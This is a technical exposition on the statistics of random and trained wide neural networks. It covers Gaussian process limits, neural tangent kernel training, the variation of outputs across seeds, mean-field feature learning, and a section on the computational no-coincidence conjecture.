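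Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the logarithm of the length of a vector becomes Gaussian when many large random matrices multiply it in turn. They used this to study how gradients grow or shrink in random ReLU networks. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) identifies the ratio L/n, the effective depth, as the measure of distance from the Gaussian limit. If L and n grow together so that L/n approaches a number α, the output of a ReLU network on one input behaves like

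s × Z₁ × exp(−μ + √μ Z₂), with μ = 5α/4,

where s is the standard deviation in the ordinary Gaussian limit, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables.

For 100 layers of width 100, α is 1. The exponential factor has a median of about 0.29, but its mean square is exactly 1. The annealed mean square of the output is therefore the same as in the Gaussian limit, although most networks have much smaller outputs and a few have very large ones. Even the mean squared activation no longer concentrates. The annealed mean square would usually overestimate the size of one such network's outputs.

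In simulations, Matthews and colleagues compared the outputs of 2,000 random networks on ten inputs with 2,000 draws from the corresponding Gaussian process, and found that the discrepancy fell as the networks got wider and rose as they got deeper. Celli has since proved that the Gaussian limit still holds for a broad class of activation functions if the depth L grows no faster than the cube root of log n, where n is the width. At that rate, doubling the depth requires raising the width to the eighth power. Celli does not regard this condition as sharp, and obtains a bound of order L/n for ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and one input.

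### When outputs on different inputs are independent

The kernel recursion also shows how the correlation between two inputs changes as they pass through many layers. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) set the biases to 0 and choose the weight variance so that every sum keeps a variance of 1. They find that the outputs of a very wide and deep network on different inputs are nearly independent, as if the network gave each input a fresh random answer, exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean 0 under the standard Gaussian distribution.

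Tanh meets this condition because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU does not, because its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, but subtracting that constant makes it meet the condition. The table shows the two inputs at 60° as they pass through infinitely wide networks.

| Hidden layers | Correlation with ReLU | Correlation with ReLU minus 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
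| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The proof writes φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. For a standard Gaussian z, different polynomials in this list are uncorrelated. If two Gaussian variables have correlation k, then the polynomials of degree m in the two variables have correlation kᵐ. A layer therefore changes a correlation of k into

C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …,

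where cₘ is the share of φ's mean square that comes from the polynomial of degree m. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.

The constant term c₀ is the squared mean of φ divided by its mean square. For ReLU it is 1/π, about 0.32, so even two perpendicular inputs have correlated outputs after one hidden layer. Further layers push the correlation towards 1. If φ has mean 0, then C(0) = 0. Since C(1) = 1 and C curves upwards between 0 and 1, C(k) is smaller than k in that range, and each layer reduces a positive correlation. Near 0, each layer multiplies the correlation by about c₁, which is 0.73 for the shifted ReLU. Negative correlations also end up at 0. The theorem requires a nonlinear φ because a linear one has C(k) = k and leaves every correlation unchanged.

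The theorem excludes inputs that are multiples of each other, such as x and −x. Dunbar and Aaronson also rely on an approximation from Roberts and Yaida's textbook that ignores small finite-width effects. For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with depth for the remaining non-Gaussian terms to be as small as the correlations.

Because of this near-independence, a wide, deep tanh network of this kind will usually give a positive output for about half of a large collection of inputs. This behavior depends on the scale of the weights and biases as well as on the activation function. Lee and colleagues describe an "ordered" phase of tanh networks, in which the biases dominate and the outputs on all inputs become almost perfectly correlated as depth increases. With larger weights, tanh networks are in a "chaotic" phase, where similar inputs become less similar from layer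 to layer.

The phrase "random networks almost never do this" has no definite meaning until we specify the architecture and the scaling. For example, when very wide ReLU networks with two hidden layers receive 20 mutually perpendicular inputs, every pair of outputs has a correlation of about 0.49, and all 20 outputs are positive in roughly 5% of networks. With the shifted ReLU, the outputs are independent in the infinite-width limit, and all 20 are positive in about one network in a million. In both ensembles, each individual output is positive in half of the networks.

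### Properties that random networks almost never have

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted networks with nearly independent outputs because of a conjecture about coincidences. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the decimal digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

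The circuits are reversible, which means that different inputs always lead to different outputs. Each takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this form, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. If the outputs behave like independent random draws, the probability of P is about

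(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The true share of circuits with P is larger, because some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, have P by design.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a short string of advice. Every circuit with P has some advice string that makes the algorithm accept, while 99% of random circuits have none. "Fast" and "short" mean at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. The advice need not prove that P holds, since the algorithm may also accept some circuits that lack P. If the conjecture required the algorithm to reject all such circuits, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an unproved statement that any true claim of a certain kind has a short proof.

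A circuit with P almost certainly has some special structure, rather than being a typical draw that has P by chance. It belongs to a much narrower reference class of circuits with such structure, for which frequencies in the full ensemble are a poor guide. According to the conjecture, a short string can also always identify enough of this structure for a fast algorithm to recognize it.

The choice of ensemble mattered here too. ARC first considered ordinary random circuits and the property of returning 1 on every input. But under some natural ways of sampling these circuits, most deep ones compute a constant function, so the property is not surprising. An algorithm could also check for it fairly well by trying a few inputs, without any advice.

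Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth proportional to log n. Their property is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n coordinates are all negative. Taken literally, this property is not rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is 1. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 1/e (37%) of random networks have none. The checker would have to accept all of these networks while accepting at most 1% of random networks. Applying the property to only half of the output coordinates would avoid the problem, because the expected number would rise to 2^(n/2) and the chance of finding none would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

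The theorem applies to a fixed set of inputs, whereas the number of inputs in the conjecture grows exponentially with the width. For reversible circuits of polynomial size, other researchers have proved that the dependence between outputs is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson prove only that it is polynomially small for neural networks, and say that anything smaller may require exponential width. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

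The conjecture interests ARC because of trained networks, which have far lower loss on their training examples than random networks do. ARC believes that their structure must explain this, and says it might abandon that belief if the conjecture were disproved. A proof alone would be of limited practical help, because the conjecture is only that suitable advice exists and doesn't cover how to find it.

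## Training with a fixed kernel: the distribution of trained outputs

The Gaussian process limit describes networks before training. Under the standard scaling of the weights, we can also calculate how a very wide network changes during training, and the distribution of its output over seeds is again Gaussian. The calculation uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

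### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose that gradient descent moves the weights in very small steps, and that the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on training inputs x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …. A step that reduces the error at one training input moves every weight a little, so it also changes the outputs at other inputs. The output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

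with Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ × ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ.

The second sum runs over all the weights θₚ, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. If Θ(x, xᵢ) is large, raising the output at xᵢ also raises the output at x by a large amount. The equation holds for any network, but it is usually impossible to solve because Θ depends on the weights, which differ between seeds and change during training.

Width removes both difficulties. Take the ReLU network from the earlier sections, with one hidden layer, weights wᵢ into hidden unit i and weight aᵢ out of it. The derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is ReLU(wᵢ·x)/√n. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢx/√n if the unit is on (meaning that wᵢ·x is positive) and 0 otherwise. The kernel is therefore

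Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ReLU(wᵢ·x) ReLU(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² (x·x′) onᵢ(x) onᵢ(x′)],

where onᵢ(x) is 1 if unit i is on for x and 0 if it is off. The output has a factor of 1/√n in front of its sum, but the kernel multiplies two derivatives and so has a factor of 1/n. This makes it an average of n independent terms, which concentrates. For an input of length 1, Θ(x, x) has mean 1 and standard deviation √(3/n) across random networks, or about 0.017 at width 10,000. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of a deeper network also approaches a deterministic limit, which depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights.

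The kernel also stays nearly constant during training. Suppose a network of width 10,000 is trained on a single input x of length 1, where its output must rise by 1. Training then changes each aᵢ by about ReLU(wᵢ·x)/100. For most units this is less than 0.01, while the weights start with a typical size of 1. These changes all push the output in the same direction and together produce half of the rise. Equally small changes to the wᵢ produce the other half. Since the kernel is an average over the hidden units, and most of them change so little, the kernel changes very little too.

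In the kernel regime, which many papers call "lazy training", the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The argument for this depends on dividing the output by √n. Under some other scalings, the hidden units change substantially even in the infinite-width limit.

### The trained output

With a fixed kernel, we can solve the equation. Write X for the list of training inputs, Y for their labels, Θ(X, X) for the table of kernel values between training inputs, and Θ(x, X) for the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. The errors on the training inputs follow

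d(f(X) − Y)/dt = −Θ(X, X) (f(X) − Y).

If λ is an eigenvalue of Θ(X, X), the part of the error along its eigenvector shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so training fits some patterns in the labels much sooner than others. If all the eigenvalues are positive, every error eventually disappears. Adding up the changes at x over the whole of training gives

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)),

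where f₀ is the network's function before training and f∞ is its function at the end. The network keeps its initial output at x and adds a weighted sum of the corrections that it needed on the training inputs. If x is itself a training input, the initial output cancels and the result is exactly the label.

As an example, let the ReLU network have one training input x₁ with label 1.34, and let x be a test input at an angle of 49° to it, both of length 1. In the wide limit, Θ(x₁, x₁) = 1 and Θ(x, x₁) = 0.598, so

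f∞(x) = f₀(x) + 0.598 × (1.34 − f₀(x₁)) = 0.80 + f₀(x) − 0.598 f₀(x₁).

### The spread over seeds

Nearly every sufficiently wide network has the same kernel values, so f₀ is the only part of the formula that still depends on the seed. The initial outputs are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance K, the Gaussian process kernel. The trained output is a constant plus a linear combination of them, so it is Gaussian too. If A stands for the row of numbers Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹, and A′ for the corresponding row at a second test input x′, then

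mean at x = A Y

covariance of x and x′ = K(x, x′) − A K(X, x′) − A′ K(X, x) + A K(X, X) A′ᵀ.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derives these formulas and versions for a network that has not finished training. The mean depends on the labels, but the covariance depends only on the inputs and the recipe.

In the example, K(x, x) and K(x₁, x₁) are both 0.5 and K(x, x₁) is 0.359. The variance at x is therefore 0.5 − 2 × 0.598 × 0.359 + 0.598² × 0.5 ≈ 0.25. The trained output has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5 across seeds. Zero is 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, so the output is negative in about 5.5% of runs.

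Far from the training data, most of the initial randomness remains after training. At a test input perpendicular to x₁, the trained output has mean 0.21 and is negative in about 38% of runs. Its standard deviation is 0.68, compared with 0.71 before training.

### From 5.5% to a definite answer

Suppose a developer has chosen a seed for this recipe and wants to know whether the trained network's output at x will be negative. Direct inference from the run ensemble gives a probability of 5.5%. But the seed fixes the starting weights, so the developer can run the untrained network on x and x₁ and put both outputs into the formula.

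Suppose the first result is f₀(x) = −1. Among networks with that initial output, about 22% end up negative at x. If the second result is f₀(x₁) = 0, the trained output will be 0.80 − 1 = −0.20. If it is f₀(x₁) = −0.7, the trained output will be about 0.22. In a very wide network, these two numbers settle the sign before training has even begun. (At finite width the formula is slightly wrong, so a result very close to 0 would leave some doubt.)

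The two initial outputs are a subset defeater for the 5.5% figure, and the developer needs only two evaluations of a network whose weights are already on disk to get them. The 5.5% is still the right figure for a customer who knows the recipe but has neither the seed nor the weights. It also helps with planning, because a developer who starts 1,000 runs should expect about 55 negative outputs.

The figure also depends on how the networks are initialized, independently of the data. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) studies a paired initialization, in which every hidden unit starts with an identical twin whose output weight has the opposite sign. The twins cancel, so every untrained network returns exactly 0. Using this initialization in the example leaves the limiting kernel and the mean of 0.80 unchanged. But because every run now starts from the same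 function, every run gives 0.80 in the limit, and none gives a negative output.

### Why this is not a Bayesian posterior

The 5.5% describes the distribution of trained outputs at x, not the probability that the correct value there is negative. A Bayesian could estimate that probability by treating the initialization ensemble as a prior over functions and keeping only the functions that already match the training labels. Gradient descent instead changes every random function until it matches. The two procedures generally lead to different distributions.

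The Bayesian posterior mean is K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y, which uses K where the trained network's mean uses Θ. Lee and colleagues point out that the distribution of trained outputs matches the posterior if training changes only the last layer's weights, because the tangent kernel then equals K. Training the earlier layers adds terms from their derivatives to Θ but doesn't change the distribution of the initial function f₀, so f₀ varies too little for the trained outputs to follow a posterior with Θ as the prior kernel.

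*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) supplies the missing variance by adding to each network a second random function, with covariance Θ − K, that stays fixed during training. At initialization, the sum of the network and this function has covariance Θ. After training, the sum is a draw from the posterior that has Θ as its prior kernel. The table applies the three procedures to our example.

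| Procedure | Mean at x | Standard deviation | Chance of a negative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of all layers | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5.5% |
| Bayesian inference with prior kernel K, or training only the last layer | 0.96 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| Training all layers with the added random function | 0.80 | 0.80 | 16% |

All three rows use the same architecture and the same training example. The 5.5% describes what ordinary training produces. The 2.5% and the 16% are also degrees of belief about the correct value, but only for someone who accepts the corresponding prior. He and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, the correction makes predictions more conservative than those of ordinary ensembles.

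*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial Bayesian interpretation of classifiers trained with a penalty for moving the weights from their initial values. In this interpretation, each trained network is the most probable function given the training data and a prior centred on that network's initial function. Changing the seed therefore changes the prior, so the spread over seeds is not the uncertainty of any single Bayesian reasoner.

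### How closely finite networks follow the limit

For squared loss and a learning rate below a threshold, Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between a wide network and its linear approximation stays of order 1/√n throughout training. They also trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the formulas throughout training, and the Bayesian prediction with kernel K was noticeably different.

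In a separate experiment with ReLU networks and 128 images of handwritten digits, the kernel's relative change during training fell roughly as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n rate at which the random initial kernel approaches its limit. The kernel computed from a finite network's own starting weights therefore gave better predictions than the infinite-width kernel, so information about the individual network improves on the ensemble value even where the theory works well.

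Lee and colleagues also trained a wide residual network, an image model with connections that skip layers, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With 1,024 channels per layer, the network behaved much like its linear approximation. In their other tests, however, the approximation error grew with the number of training examples, so a width that is sufficient for 128 images may be too small for a much larger set.

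Experiments like these show agreement in particular cases, and proofs of how fast trained networks approach the limit came later. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the Wasserstein distance between the trained output and the Gaussian prediction. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square gap that can be achieved by pairing draws of the trained output with draws from the Gaussian. Its square is at most of order (log n)/n, where n is the network's width. They also simulated training for 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the measured distance shrank as the width grew.

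If the constant in the bound were 1, the distance at width 10,000 would be about 0.03. A distance of that size still allows a few networks to be far from their Gaussian partners. For an output with predicted mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5, the predicted share of negative outputs is 5.5%, but the true share could be anywhere between about 1.4% and 11.5%. The bound therefore supports statements about the typical size of the output better than it supports the predicted share of negative outputs.

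The full bound contains another term, which grows with the eighth power of the training time. It comes from rare starting weights for which the proof cannot control the kernel well. The term is negligible if the training time grows no faster than some power of the width, but Mosig García and colleagues have no bound that holds for all times at once. Their theorem also requires a smooth, bounded activation function. This excludes ReLU, although they expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

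The same three mathematicians later wrote *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, which covers deep networks and some transformer-type designs, but only before training. For trained networks, they cite their extension of these bounds, which is limited to networks with one hidden layer.

Other 2026 results concern the kernel itself. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the kernel of a deep network with Gaussian starting weights is close to its limit for all pairs of inputs at once. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) relies on an earlier theorem that a ReLU network's kernel stays close to the limit throughout training, provided that the initialization is mirrored and the network is sufficiently wide.

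"Sufficiently wide" can mean extremely wide. Zhu used Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step, to verify a convergence theorem for tanh networks with one hidden layer. The theorem requires between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion hidden units for 16 training inputs, and at least 10 quadrillion for 32. Nearly all of that width is needed to prove that the kernel does not move. Proving that the initial kernel concentrates requires only a few hundred million units for 16 inputs. These widths guarantee convergence, but the experiments at width 8,192 suggest that they are not necessary for it. At realistic widths, one has to measure a network to be confident that it is in the kernel regime.

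### Depth and the choice of loss

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, found that whether a network is in the kernel regime depends on its depth and initialization as well as its width. If the starting weights make gradients grow from layer to layer, a deep network's kernel is random at initialization and changes significantly during training. If the gradients shrink instead, the network is in the kernel regime but soon becomes untrainable as the depth increases. According to *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023), the widths required by proofs of kernel behavior increase with a power of the number of layers, such as the sixth, or even exponentially.

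Whether the linear approximation holds also depends on the loss. Classifiers usually minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If each training example has one correct label with probability 1, the loss approaches 0 without reaching it, so a network that fits all the labels keeps increasing its outputs. Its weights eventually move too far for the linear approximation to hold. Lee and colleagues had already seen outputs grow without limit, and *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) contrasts this problem with regression, where the kernel converges to a fixed one.

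Plenk and colleagues identify two ways to stay in the kernel regime: penalizing movement of the weights away from their starting values, and label smoothing, which gives every wrong label a small positive probability so that the best outputs are finite. In either case, the gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. They can then sample trained classifiers by drawing initial outputs from a Gaussian and solving an equation for each draw. The resulting distribution closely matched that of networks they retrained from different seeds. This distribution need not be Gaussian, because the trained outputs are no longer a linear function of the initial ones.

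### Networks that leave the kernel regime

In ordinary finite-width networks, the kernel changes a great deal during training. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes this as typical and cites 2020 measurements by Fort and colleagues, in which the kernel changed quickly during the first few epochs and much more slowly afterwards. After such a change, the formula for f∞ and the mean and covariance over seeds no longer hold with the initial kernel.

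*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) shows the size of the resulting error by comparing a trained network with regression based on its kernel. Both predict a temperature associated with a material. In one comparison, the network's error was 2.11 kelvin. Regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the kernel measured after training, but 21.7 kelvin with the kernel from the random initialization. In a second comparison, the three errors were 7.20, 7.61 and 31.9 kelvin. A kernel still accounts for most of what this network does, but training produced that kernel, and nobody could have calculated it from the initialization ensemble alone.

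Aitchison (2019) argued in *Why bigger is not always better* that a network with a fixed kernel cannot learn internal representations, and noted that infinite Bayesian networks performed considerably worse than the best finite ones. But Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which infinite networks matched or outperformed finite ones for many fully connected designs. The infinite networks did worse for convolutional designs without pooling, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

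Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a network is in the kernel regime, because different predictors can have the same error rate. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) added a layer to a network and updated the kernel to match, but the two prediction errors did not change in the same way. A Gaussian process kernel that does not account for training also gave errors very close to those of the tangent kernel. They concluded that the claimed equivalence between trained networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice.

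In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud (2025) challenges two common conclusions from the theory: that hidden activations stay fixed in infinitely wide networks, and that the kernel's predictions stop depending on the data as depth increases. Even if St-Arnaud is right, anyone who applies the 5.5% to a particular recipe still needs evidence that its networks stay close to their linear approximation. It would help to measure, on a smaller run, how far the kernel moves during training and how well the formula predicts the final outputs from the initial ones. If the formula predicts them well, it can also replace the 5.5% with a definite answer for any network whose starting weights are known.

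## Training that changes features: why seed variation shrinks with width

In the kernel regime, much of the initial function's randomness survives training at any width. Under a different scaling of the weights and learning rate with width, training changes the hidden units however wide the network is, which is called feature learning. As width grows, the trained function then approaches the same limit for every seed.

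### Dividing by the width

Take the ReLU network with one hidden layer again, but divide the sum by n instead of √n:

f(x) = (1/n) × [a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ·x)].

The output is now an average over neurons, which theorists call the mean-field scaling. Before training, the output's standard deviation across seeds is 0.71/√n, or about 0.007 at width 10,000, so nearly every wide network starts close to the zero function. Each weight also has less influence on the output, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to n to keep training at the same pace. At width 10,000, the weights must change about a hundred times more than under the old scaling, which makes the changes comparable in size to the starting weights.

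With a single training input x₁ of length 1, we can follow these changes exactly. Write uᵢ for wᵢ·x₁. As long as unit i is on, gradient descent in very small steps gives

aᵢ(s) = aᵢ cosh s + uᵢ sinh s

uᵢ(s) = uᵢ cosh s + aᵢ sinh s,

where s starts at 0, increases during training and is the same for every unit. Training ends when the average of aᵢ(s) ReLU(uᵢ(s)) reaches the label. For the label 1.34 from the earlier example, this happens at s ≈ 0.90 in the wide limit. By then about a tenth of all units have switched off for x₁, whereas in the kernel regime almost none would.

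At a test input perpendicular to x₁, the trained output tends to about 0.17, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.90/√n. Under the old scaling, about 38% of runs gave a negative output at any large width. Under the mean-field scaling, a Gaussian approximation puts that share at about 3% at width 100. At width 10,000, zero is 19 standard deviations below the mean, so in practice no run gives a negative output.

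### An equation for the neurons

With many training inputs there is usually no such formula, but the seed still has little effect in a wide network, for the same reason. A neuron's movement depends on its own weights and on the network's current errors. Those errors depend on the other neurons only through their average, which is nearly the same for every seed if there are enough neurons.

Write θ = (a, w) for one neuron's weights and ρₜ for the distribution of neurons at training time t. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the output, so ρₜ determines the network's function fₜ. In the infinite-width limit,

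∂ρₜ/∂t = −∇·(ρₜ vₜ)

vₜ(θ) = average over training examples of (y − fₜ(x)) ∇θ[a φ(w·x)].

The second line gives the velocity of a neuron with weights θ, and the first describes how the distribution changes as neurons move at that velocity. Neither line contains anything random, so the starting distribution ρ₀ and the data determine the trained function.

*Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) proves that the gap between a finite network's distribution of neurons and the limit ρₜ, multiplied by √n, approaches a Gaussian process as the width n grows. The theorem covers smooth, bounded activation functions and a number of training steps proportional to the width. It accounts for randomness in both the training samples and the starting weights.

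The variance of an output across seeds therefore falls roughly as 1/n, and its standard deviation as 1/√n. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at width 256, it will be about 0.025 at width 4,096, because multiplying the width by 16 divides the standard deviation by 4. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of this output, which approaches 0.05 as width grows. About 31% of seeds then give the wrong sign at width 256, and about 2.3% at width 4,096. If the output instead approaches exactly 0, its sign can still depend on the seed at any width.

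Training could enlarge the initial differences, since a neuron that starts in a slightly unusual place affects all the others. But Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, found conditions under which the spread at the end of training is no larger than it would be for n neurons drawn afresh from the final distribution. If the limiting network also fits every training label and approaches that fit fast enough, the spread at the 1/√n scale eventually vanishes. They measure the spread only on the training inputs.

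In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) trained 1,000 tanh networks, each with one hidden layer of width 256, on a single example. The variance of the output across networks went to zero at the training input but not at a test input, where it settled at a lower value when feature learning was stronger. Squared deviations from the infinite-width limit fell in inverse proportion to width, as their theory predicts. The theory also covers deep networks, though they describe its derivation as rigorous by the standards of physics, not as a formal proof. In linear networks of depth four, stronger feature learning could temporarily increase the variance during training.

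### Deeper networks

Yang and Hu extended this kind of scaling to deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). They sorted a family of rules for scaling weights and learning rates with the width n into those that lead to the kernel regime and those that allow feature learning. The standard parametrization leads to the kernel regime. Their maximal-update parametrization allows feature learning and keeps the usual scaling in the hidden layers. In one equivalent form, it divides the last layer's sum by n instead of √n and makes the learning rate proportional to n. The hidden layers then change at a rate that does not depend on the width, instead of one that falls as 1/√n. For one hidden layer, this is essentially the mean-field scaling.

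Most practitioners still use the standard parametrization, according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026). Their networks learn features anyway, plausibly because the widths are finite and the learning rates are larger than the infinite-width analysis allows. Seed variation in such networks is not guaranteed to shrink as 1/n. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that the infinite-width limit can be misleading for them. In small multilayer perceptrons trained at the best learning rate for width 256, finite-width effects obscured the predicted scaling up to width 1,024.

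### Comparing networks of different widths

If networks with the maximal-update parametrization have a common limit, sufficiently wide ones should behave alike even when their widths differ. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and transformers in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). In most of their experiments, they trained the networks on each example only once, or on altered copies of it. The table gives the approximate width at which the loss curves came close to those of the widest networks.

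| Data | Network | Width | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | ResNet-18 | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet (about a million photographs) | ResNet-18 | 512 | Four passes with heavily altered copies |
| Wikitext-103 (text) | Transformer with four layers | 4,000 | One pass |

Networks with similar losses can give different answers, so Vyas and colleagues also compared individual predictions. They recorded the score each network gave to the correct label of a held-out image, or to a word hidden from the transformer. As width grew, these scores approached those of the widest network.

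Vyas and colleagues studied the effect of the seed by training small groups of networks from different starting weights, with eight networks in one CIFAR-5m experiment. The standard deviation of the training loss was too small to see on their plots, and averaging the outputs of several wide networks barely improved the loss. All the networks in a group saw the data in the same order, so this comparison covers only part of the run ensemble.

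The agreement between widths weakened later in training on ImageNet and on text, where narrower networks fell behind. Their excess loss late in training followed power laws whose exponents were clearly different from the 1 that the theory predicts. Even after averaging over seeds, a group of narrow networks did worse than one wide network. Narrow networks can therefore agree closely with one another while all of them are far from the infinite-width limit, so a small spread over seeds is evidence that the run ensemble is concentrated, but not that the limit describes it well.

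The results were less consistent when training repeated the data. With 200,000 images and many passes, differences in training loss persisted at the largest widths, although those in test loss nearly vanished. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were noisy, the seed variance was much larger, and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. Jordan's networks, which disagreed about picture 776, made 64 passes over their training images, so their disagreement is compatible with the close agreement that Vyas and colleagues found in single-pass training.

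Vyas and colleagues point out that their results apply when width grows and training time stays fixed, but developers usually train larger models for longer. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) examines models whose size and training time grow together to make the best use of computing power. When each loss curve was rescaled so that compute and loss both equaled 1 at the end of training, the curves from models of different sizes coincided. If the learning rate decayed during training, the remaining differences between curves were smaller than the noise between seeds. The curves stopped matching when the training settings scaled badly with model size, so comparing them can serve as a check on those settings. The result concerns only the loss, not individual predictions.

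### Typical of the run ensemble, unlike the initialization ensemble

In the worked example, the trained network's output at the perpendicular test input is about 0.17. At width 10,000, this is 24 standard deviations from the mean of the initialization ensemble, but almost every run of the recipe ends within 0.03 of 0.17. The output is therefore typical of the run ensemble, even though it would be extremely unusual in the initialization ensemble.

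The same contrast appears inside realistic networks. In the last block of Vyas and colleagues' ResNets, the inputs to the activation functions had a Gaussian distribution before training. After training, the distribution had shifted and was clearly not Gaussian, but it was very similar across widths. In the transformers, it stayed closer to Gaussian, with a different mean and spread. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) measures how far a network has moved by dividing the change in its hidden features by their original size.

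Direct inference from the run ensemble is fairly safe for a property that concentrates in this way. In the kernel regime, knowing two outputs of the untrained network was enough to overturn a 5.5% estimate. Here such information would change the estimate very little, because the property barely varies between seeds. A developer can also learn a lot about the ensemble from one finished run if they have reason to believe the ensemble is concentrated. They could get such a reason by measuring the spread over seeds in smaller networks and checking that it falls as 1/√n.

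None of this justifies using frequencies from the initialization ensemble for a trained network. The ensemble matters here because ρ₀ is the starting point of the equation for the neurons. Changing the data or the variance of the starting weights can move the limit for every seed at once.

### When small differences grow

The usual proof compares the finite network with the infinite one step by step, and its bound on the squared gap scales as e^(Lt)/n, where L measures how quickly the gradients can change. For Lt = 10, the exponential factor is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful for long training unless the network is extremely wide.

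Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, tracked each neuron more closely instead of assuming this worst case. A small displacement of a neuron tends to shrink where the loss around it curves upwards, and grows where the loss curves downwards. For certain problems whose target depends on a single direction in the input, they proved that the width need only grow as a power of the input dimension, even over long training. Their general theorem requires that moving one neuron has little effect on the others on average, and that the loss is convex near the solution.

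Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained a bound that holds at all times if the infinite network's excess loss over the best achievable value falls faster than 1/t². If that excess falls as t^(−c), the squared gap at width n is at most of order n^(−c/6), or 1/n once c reaches 6. For c = 3, making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times the width. The result also covers finite training sets and step sizes, but still only one hidden layer.

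A seed can have a lasting effect when it determines which of two equally good solutions a network reaches. Let z measure which solution the network is approaching, from −1 to 1. By symmetry, an infinitely wide network may start at exactly 0 and stay there, while a network of finite width n starts about 1/√n to one side. If this displacement grows as eᵗ, where t is training time, it becomes large at about t = ½ ln n, which is 4.6 at width 10,000 and 6.9 at width 1 million. For any fixed training time, a sufficiently wide network therefore stays near 0, consistent with the limit theorems. Extra width only delays the split, and with longer training half the runs end near 1 and half near −1.

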